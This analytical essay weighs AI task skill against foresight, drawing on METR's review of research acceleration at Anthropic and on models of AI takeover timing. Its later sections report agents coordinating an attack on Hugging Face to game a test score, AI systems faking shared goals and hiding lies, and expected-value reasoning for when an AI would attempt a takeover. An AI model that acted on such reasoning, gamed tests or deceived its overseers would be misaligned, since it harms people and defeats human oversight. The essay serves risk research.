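An agent with great skill and little foresight is most useful for designing and running experiments. OpenAI's agents, for example, did best at monitoring training runs. Choosing ideas takes the most judgement. Analysis also takes some, because somebody has to decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug.

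AI agents can still help improve the next model if people supply the strategic judgement. Suppose a researcher decides that the next model should be better at long-term planning and has agents build and compare 200 training methods. The agents don't need foresight for this, but they need a test that shows which methods improved the model's planning. If the test is whether a three-year plan succeeds, adding more agents won't produce a result any sooner.

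AI research will probably fix the weaknesses that developers can measure fastest, and research judgement may be one of them. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. A laboratory that runs many small experiments collects the answers to such questions as a by-product and could use them as verifiable rewards in training.

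Even so, a model trained this way might learn to judge one-day experiments well but still judge one-year projects poorly. Chan and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mainly test software engineering and largely leave out the choice of ideas, so outsiders might not notice the difference.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They saw test scores for unreleased models, computing and spending data, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 people. In its 5 November report, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's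 account at length.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, it would be about 1.2 times the old one without AI's help.

Some of the acceleration may come from the switch to reasoning models rather than from AI assistance. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models, and METR's baseline starts in March 2024, before the first reasoning models appeared. METR accepted that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025.

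Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of its most capable internal model thought, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered informal polls with little effort and because individual employees working faster doesn't mean the company speeds up by the same amount.

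The amount of code is a firmer measure, but it has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone had at least doubled a researcher's effective output by then. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his estimate.

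If researchers really were 12 times as productive while the models improved only twice as fast, something other than labour would have to be holding progress back. It could be a shortage of computing power for experiments or of ideas worth testing. METR found no sign of a significant limit in algorithms, computing or data for the next 12 months. But its view of the possible limits changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the result.

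Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public and redacted most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them on commercial and safety grounds.

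METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic, which is some reason to trust its judgement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public August risk report understated the acceleration. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team.

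METR's conclusion is about "well-specified tasks", a qualification that is important for foresight. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the report, includes METR's further doubts about how far the acceleration extends to broader and less well-specified work. It also lists the index's focus on verifiable tasks as a reason METR may have overestimated the speed-up. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting people, and McCandlish's summary was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

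The report is therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up the growth of task skill while people still choose the direction. If foresight has kept improving at its old pace, this acceleration has widened the gap.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic described its own index of automation in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

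Many curves fit two figures. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 51% in February 2027. If the log-odds rise steadily instead, and the first figure was exactly 1%, it will reach 92% by then. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so the index may partly reflect how those models rate themselves.

An agent can lead a project without having decided that it was worth doing. If people still chose every project, and those choices made up 5% of the work, Claude could lead the other 95% and the index would look almost complete. Mollick's argument about bottlenecks would then apply, because people's choices would determine how much the rest of the work was worth.

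### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Feedback can speed up progress for a while, or it can keep progress accelerating even with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the second kind of acceleration self-sustaining, and work out what separates it from the first in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Their main quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training computing. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

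r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, the percentage growth in efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. e is the proportional rise in research productivity for each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index, and c measures how many points the index gains as efficiency grows.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They set c at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop then sustains itself if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. They estimate that e has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

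That makes the product about 0.59. Doubling efficiency currently makes research about 1.5 times as productive, but it would have to make research twice as productive for progress to keep up its pace unaided.

A loop below the threshold can still make a big difference. If extra staff and computing alone would raise efficiency by one unit a year, the feedback adds 0.59 of a unit, then 0.59 of that addition, and so on, for a total approaching 2.4 units. So METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled is compatible with a loop that would slow down if Anthropic stopped adding people and chips.

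The result is sensitive to the estimates, though. The estimate that efficiency triples every year covers only pre-training, and the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold yearly growth across all of training. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the current 9%. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

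Cunningham and colleagues also think e has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In a note for METR (2026), two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

Even a strong feedback loop might not improve foresight. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so they could accelerate while the broad ones did not. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration could cover most tasks that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and that the resulting progress would be "exceptionally jagged", though it could eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

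An acceleration may also run out because AI helps with only part of the research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient would cut the total by 45%, but even eliminating its computing entirely would cut the total by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. They name a lack of "taste" as one reason human labour could become the bottleneck.

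Much therefore depends on whether AI research needs the kind of foresight that AI lacks. If it does, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research will slow down until foresight improves, and developers will have strong reason to concentrate on that. If it doesn't, the loop can keep accelerating while foresight lags. Foresight is more likely to catch up in the first case, although the loop would help less at the start.

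### Forecasts from trends

The AI Futures Project, which also published AI 2027, released a model in December 2025 that treats research taste as a separate problem from coding. In the model, AI automates coding in the first stage and research taste in the second. Research taste is roughly the judgement part of foresight, applied to AI research. In the third stage, AI systems that can do all the research improve their successors, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

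The first milestone is the Automated Coder, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date there from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In its delayed second-quarter update, the project reported slightly shorter timelines and more confidence in its model.

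Mid-2028 is therefore a forecast for task skill. The original model based it on METR's time horizons for coding, the kind of trend developers can measure best. A company could reach the milestone and still need people to choose its experiments. The second stage matters most for foresight but has the weakest data behind it. Its length depends on how good AI's taste is at the milestone and how quickly it improves, and nobody has tracked taste over time as well as METR has tracked coding.

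The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), reports much later dates. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100.

Much of the 22-year difference between mid-2028 and 2050 could come from the definitions. An Automated Coder has to replace people in one occupation, while the institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. That presumably includes running a company or negotiating a treaty. One lagging ability is enough to delay the 2050 date, so somebody who expects jaggedness to last could accept both forecasts.

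The definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. In the AI Futures Project's model, automated coding speeds up the research that leads to the later stages, so a gap of two decades would be surprising. Both dates can be right only if this feedback is weak or does little for the abilities that lag.

### A record of mistakes in both directions

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks at the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called these forecasts much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. It had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks thought to take people more than eight hours, though only four of them reliably. She now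 guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

By November, the reported horizon was about 40 hours, or one working week. At the latest doubling rate, it would be a little over 50 hours by the end of December. Cotra's January median was therefore too low, but her correction may be too high. The comparison is rough because her guess applied to METR's older tasks, and METR has since changed them.

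Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has also erred in both directions. He had thought much larger reinforcement learning runs might bring very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. By August, after GPT-5's release, progress had been only somewhat faster than before, and he thought AI research was less likely to be fully automated very soon. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

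These cases show that forecasts of AI progress are unreliable, but not that the errors are always in the same direction. Writers are also more likely to publish a correction after a large miss than after a roughly accurate forecast, so a series of published corrections makes the errors look more consistent than they are.

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress on software may also be underestimating progress on foresight, depending on why they were wrong. If they underrated improvements that help with everything, such as better reasoning, their forecasts for foresight are probably too slow as well. But if they underrated how much developers could gain by training on millions of checkable tasks, the mistake has little bearing on work that nobody can check.

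Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports the second explanation. It forecasts that, by the end of 2026, AI systems will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. The forecast for the 90% horizon on the same tasks is more like hours or days. This forecast of extremely fast progress is compatible with expecting little progress in judgement.

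Cotra's argument would connect the two. She observes that the longer a project is, the more easily people can divide it. Nobody could split an hour of debugging among several programmers, because each action depends on the one before, but a month's work on a shopping website divides into parts such as the checkout and the stock list. If that holds for larger projects too, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage the project and others would work on its parts, and all would keep detailed records so that none had to remember the whole project. Agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could keep far better records than any human team.

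She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole in ways that written records don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed this understanding might itself be a two-month task. The managing agent would then need a horizon of two months instead of six, a difference of about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months of progress at METR's latest rate. That would help, but the agent would still have to do the planning, which is the hard part for a system that lacks foresight.

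The argument also works much better for software than for strategy. A website's designer can specify the checkout and the stock list before anyone starts, but the restaurant owner can't specify what she will do in her third year until she has seen how her competitor responds in the first. An AI manager could assign each week's work, have all of it done well, and still fail because it didn't notice in time that the plan had stopped making sense.

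## Whether foresight arrives before the power to disempower humans

A plan to take control from people could fail in the same way as the AI manager's business plan. People might discover it and stop it, or it might succeed at first and then collapse when the power stations began to break down. The outcome depends largely on whether an AI able to disempower humans would already understand what it would need afterwards.

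### What the AI would have to foresee

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), describes the kind of system that could permanently disempower people. It has three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, using a model of the world.
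- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world is accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

The last two of Carlsmith's three conditions are parts of foresight, so a system with no foresight would not meet them. But he sets a modest standard for strategic awareness. The system has to be about as good as a person at answering questions such as what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Most people could answer that without knowing how to run a chip factory, so a system could meet all three conditions and still not know how to survive without humans.

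In Cotra and Lee's discussion, Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know isn't written down. An AI that had learned about chip-making mainly from text could easily underestimate how much it still had to learn.

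The AI could avoid much of it by keeping people at work. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society by giving instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. To keep control this way, the AI would have to realise that it needed people and know how to keep them cooperating, but it wouldn't have to know how to do their jobs.

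Foresight would restrain an AI only if the AI cared about the future it foresaw. In a later essay, Carlsmith adds that an AI's goals need to extend far enough into the future for the AI to gain power and then use it. An AI that cared only about finishing a task today might know that its actions would cut off its electricity next month, and go ahead anyway.

### Weakest link or single success

Suppose that taking control involves several abilities, and that ability i becomes good enough at date tᵢ. If the AI needs all of them, the date at which it could disempower people is

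T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

If any one of them is enough, the date is

T = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

As an example with invented dates, suppose an AI became good enough at hacking in 2028, persuasion in 2030, running supply chains in 2032 and foresight in 2035. It could disempower people in 2028 if hacking alone were enough, but not until 2035 if it needed all four skills.

Coey draws the same contrast. In some work, the result depends on the product of several abilities, so one weak ability ruins it, as with the bottlenecks Mollick described. In other work, one success is enough. For example, a mathematician needs only one correct proof to solve a problem, however many attempts fail.

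Carlsmith's list of what a power-seeking AI might need supports the weakest-link view, on which no AI could disempower humans until its foresight was good enough. The AI might have to hide from people looking for it, get money and computing power, and find human workers or automated factories to do physical work. It would face opponents with AI systems of their own, and an AI that beats the best individual may still lose to the best organisations. It would need foresight throughout, because its opponents would keep responding.

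The opposing view is that an AI could succeed through one exceptional skill or through numbers. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. Carlsmith thinks they might not have to coordinate. If many AI systems each stopped taking instructions and acted independently, people could lose control even though no system had planned it. The story *Slopworld 2035* goes further and imagines AI that is less intelligent than people disempowering them because of hype, greed and overconfidence. As fiction, it shows only that this outcome is conceivable.

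An AI may also be able to avoid its weakest link. Coey expects businesses to design new sequences of tasks that contain only steps at which AI is good, and an AI seeking power could choose its plan in the same way. He also points out that people can do the steps that AI does badly. If it is cheap to divide the work, the result is the product of the better ability at each step:

output = max(h₁, a₁) × max(h₂, a₂) × … × max(hₙ, aₙ)

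Here hᵢ is the human's ability at step i and aᵢ is the AI's. Coey was writing about ordinary jobs, but a human accomplice could supply the judgement an AI lacked.

Each view seems to fit a different part of the problem. Gaining power might take only one success, although that becomes harder as defences improve. Keeping power depends much more on continued success, since the electricity supply, the chips and whoever maintains them all have to keep working every year. An AI could therefore become able to disempower people well before it could keep itself running afterwards.

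It is risky to take comfort from AI's poor foresight. Coey notes that when abilities are very uneven, the best ones will be far above human level by the time the worst one reaches it, so he calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator. Weak foresight would be reassuring only if we had good reason to think that every way AI could disempower humans required strong foresight.

### A simple model of the two dates

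A simple model shows how uncertainty about the two dates affects their order. Suppose that the date when AI becomes able to disempower people and the date when it has the foresight to survive afterwards both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. The probability that power comes first is

P = Φ( d / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) )

Here d is how many years later foresight is expected to arrive, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two dates. The correlation between the dates, r, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move together perfectly. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the dates.

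In this illustration, foresight is expected one year later and both standard deviations are three years. These figures are invented, so the results are not forecasts.

| Correlation between the dates | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that power comes first | Chance that power comes first by more than three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 years | 59% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 years | 63% | 25% |
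| 0.8 | 1.9 years | 70% | 15% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 years | 85% | 2% |

The correlation between the two dates matters because a delay that affects both equally doesn't change their order. If a chip shortage pushes both back by four years, power still comes a year before foresight. When the correlation is high, most of the uncertainty comes from factors that move both dates together, so the expected order is less likely to reverse.

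A high correlation between the two arrival dates makes it more likely that whichever is expected first will come first. If foresight were expected a year before power instead of a year after, the chance that power came first would be 41% with no correlation and 30% with a correlation of 0.8.

The last column moves the other way, because a high correlation also makes a long gap unlikely. Someone worried about a long period in which AI is powerful but lacks foresight should therefore hope that the two dates are closely linked. They will be if skill and foresight both depend mainly on computing power or better general reasoning. The link will be weaker if skill comes from training on checkable work and foresight needs a method that nobody has found yet.

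The model also allows either foresight or power to come first, but under the weakest-link view, power can't come first. If there is a 50% chance that this view is right, the overall chance that power comes first falls from 70% to 35% at a correlation of 0.8. Deciding whether the weakest-link view is right could therefore matter more than estimating the correlation, which changes this chance by only 26 percentage points across the whole table.

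### Why the first attempt might be rash

*The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) argues that if many AI systems wanted to take control, the first to try would probably be one that overestimated its chances. In its simple simulation, a thousand AI systems each estimate how many years of preparation they need for an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is 10 years, and their estimates average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Each system attacks when its estimated time has passed. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, because the system with the lowest estimate attacks first.

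With ten systems, the first attack most often comes after about 7.5 years. With three, it sometimes comes on time. In another version, developers release better systems over five years, and the later ones need less preparation and judge more accurately how much they need. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years too early.

These simulations assume that the systems make independent errors, but AI systems built by similar methods may share their errors. If a shared error accounts for 80% of the variance in the thousand estimates, the first attack comes after about 7 years on average, though it is still premature roughly 19 times in 20. But a thousand identical copies would all make the same estimate, which would be as likely to be too high as too low.

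A premature attack might also succeed. The simulation doesn't show how quickly the chance of victory falls below 80% when a system attacks early, so an attack after 7 years might still have a good chance. titotal also accepts that the argument fails if AI goes from harmless to unstoppable very quickly, since no weaker system would have time to attack first.

An early takeover attempt can be a sound strategy for an AI. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that further training might change an AI's goals, or its developers might replace it. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking control now and would have a 40% chance in a year. If there is only a 20% chance that it will still exist with the same goals by then, waiting gives it an 8% chance of achieving those goals. An AI with excellent foresight would act now, and its attempt would look reckless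 to people. The post suggests that the first AI capable of a takeover might still be worse than humans at many tasks.

Readers of the post disagreed about how rational such an AI would be. One expected any system with more than about a 5% chance of success to behave quite rationally, and reckless attempts to come from weaker systems. Another replied that a system could understand the world well and still reason badly about its own future goals, because its training might never have rewarded reasoning well about them. In a further comment, a reader questioned whether takeover would be the obvious choice, since an agent weaker than the rest of the world combined has less risky ways to pursue its goals.

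Carlsmith gives a reason to expect few rash attempts to gain power. An AI that understands why power would be useful may soon understand what would happen if people caught it seeking power, because both depend on the same kind of awareness. The period of open, clumsy attempts could then be short or never happen. However, this reasoning describes a typical system, and titotal's argument depends on only one system among many being unusually overconfident.

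### What the Hugging Face incident shows

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved in an incident in which agents coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), much of their joint effort had the narrow aim of influencing how a test scored them.

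One reading is that the agents were very skilled but had little foresight. They took part in a serious attack for a test score, when a person would have expected somebody to notice and respond. But they also worked together for days, which takes some planning. If they cared only about the score, they may have foreseen the response and ignored it, in which case the attack reflects short-sighted aims rather than poor prediction.

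A reader of Cotra's Planned Obsolescence article about the incident suggested a simpler explanation. The system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating with other agents and hiding information became useful for that. If so, the incident provides little evidence about whether AI systems would seek lasting power.

Researchers could partly separate these explanations by asking similar agents, in a safe copy of the situation, what would happen after such an attack. If the agents couldn't predict the response, they lacked foresight. If they predicted it and attacked anyway, the cause would be their aims or a failure to use their own predictions. The four-in-a-row players showed that kind of failure when they wrote about distant moves but didn't consider them when choosing what to play.

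Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

### Whether a clear warning would come first

Cotra had discussed warnings more than a year earlier with Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), she asked whether, if he turned out to be wrong about the risks, he expected a clear warning sign before it was too late. He did, and he thought that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't measured the right things.

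He gave three reasons for expecting gradual change. He said that progress tends to be continuous by default, and that researchers can help keep it continuous by testing for dangerous abilities before they are fully developed. His third reason was that, without some observable sign of growing danger, a case for costly precautions would resemble a warning that aliens might land tomorrow.

The last reason is about which policies people can justify, so it isn't evidence that a warning will come. The first depends on his view that AI has to learn many practical skills inside real organisations, where errors have serious consequences and experience comes slowly. That slow learning would give people years to see AI make smaller mistakes. Narayanan would prefer weak AI systems to spread before strong ones, so that society could build something like an immune system.

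Cotra worried that this slow public stage might not happen. AI companies could use their systems mainly for their own research and train them through simulations and internal use. The systems might then become very capable before most people had seen them do practical work. She also doubted that people could rely on some AI systems to restrain others, because the systems might cooperate against human control.

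The two also disagreed about jaggedness. Narayanan thought reasoning models seemed to be making AI's abilities more uneven, because the models were good mainly at problems with clear answers. Cotra expected the unevenness to disappear eventually, perhaps suddenly. She thought AI still lacked a few general abilities, such as noticing its own errors and learning from few examples, and that gaining them could fix many weaknesses at once. If foresight improved that suddenly, there might be only a short period in which AI could make a serious attempt to disempower humans but would plan it badly.

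Cotra and Narayanan did agree on what to measure. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine finding that AI systems inside AI companies were leading teams, making purchases and moving large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads is a small step towards such evidence, but it doesn't cover the rest of the company's work.

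A warning also has to change what people do. titotal is optimistic about this because the Chernobyl accident slowed nuclear power for decades, despite killing fewer people than many assume. Carlsmith agrees that nuclear accidents had a large effect, but he notes that climate change has kept getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

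Carlsmith adds that developers might respond to a warning by removing the visible behaviour but not its cause. If they punish an AI whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect. Better foresight could help it predict which lies those are.

### Why better foresight is not simply good news

Carlsmith's later essay breaks an AI's decision to seek power into parts, and a simplified version of it shows how foresight could either prevent an attempt or make one more dangerous. An AI that weighs its options by their average results will attempt a takeover if

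pS + (1 − p)F > N

Here p is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, S and F are how much it values the results of success and failure, and N is the value of its best alternative. In the invented cases below, F is 0, N is 30, and lasting control is worth 100 to the AI.

| The AI's situation | Its estimate of p | Value it expects from success | Value of attempting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
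| It has a 5% chance but overestimates it | 40% | 100 | 40 | Attempts, and probably fails |
| It has a 5% chance and knows it | 5% | 100 | 5 | Waits |
| It has a 50% chance but doesn't foresee the collapse afterwards | 50% | 100 | 50 | Attempts, and control doesn't last if it wins |
| It has a 50% chance and foresees the collapse | 50% | 20 | 10 | Waits |
| It has a 50% chance and no longer needs people | 50% | 100 | 50 | Attempts, and may keep control |

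Better foresight prevents the attempt in the second and fourth cases, which benefits people because even an attempt that fails or leads to collapse could kill a great many of them. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, another essay by Carlsmith, assumes that the AI judges its chances fairly accurately. An overconfident AI violates that assumption, so it might attack when the usual reasoning implies it would wait.

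The AI's foresight is equally good in the last two cases. It stops waiting because it no longer depends on people, so people are protected only while it depends on them. Cotra points out that if AI systems needed only thousands or hundreds of people to maintain them, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their own work as soon as they can, to grow faster and more cheaply. A patient AI might therefore have to do little except wait for that automation.

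Waiting can also hide the danger. Redwood Research warns about AI systems that pretend to share people's goals and wait until later systems are strong enough to take control. Without failed attacks by early systems, developers would have less to study, and there would be less political support for restrictions.

On the other hand, an AI that prepares for the long term may leave more evidence. Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that an AI attempting a takeover soon would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for them. These steps would be easier to spot if they differed from what companies were already doing. For example, an AI that took control of a robot factory would attract attention, but one that advised the factory's owners to automate it might not.

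People can also influence the AI's decision. Carlsmith recommends both limiting what an AI can do and trying to shape what it wants. In the simplified version, better security lowers p, and greater satisfaction with its ordinary work raises the AI's N. With N at 60, the AI in the last row would not attack. But this works only if the AI can predict the results of its choices reasonably well, because security won't deter an AI that fails to take it into account and wrongly expects an attack to succeed.
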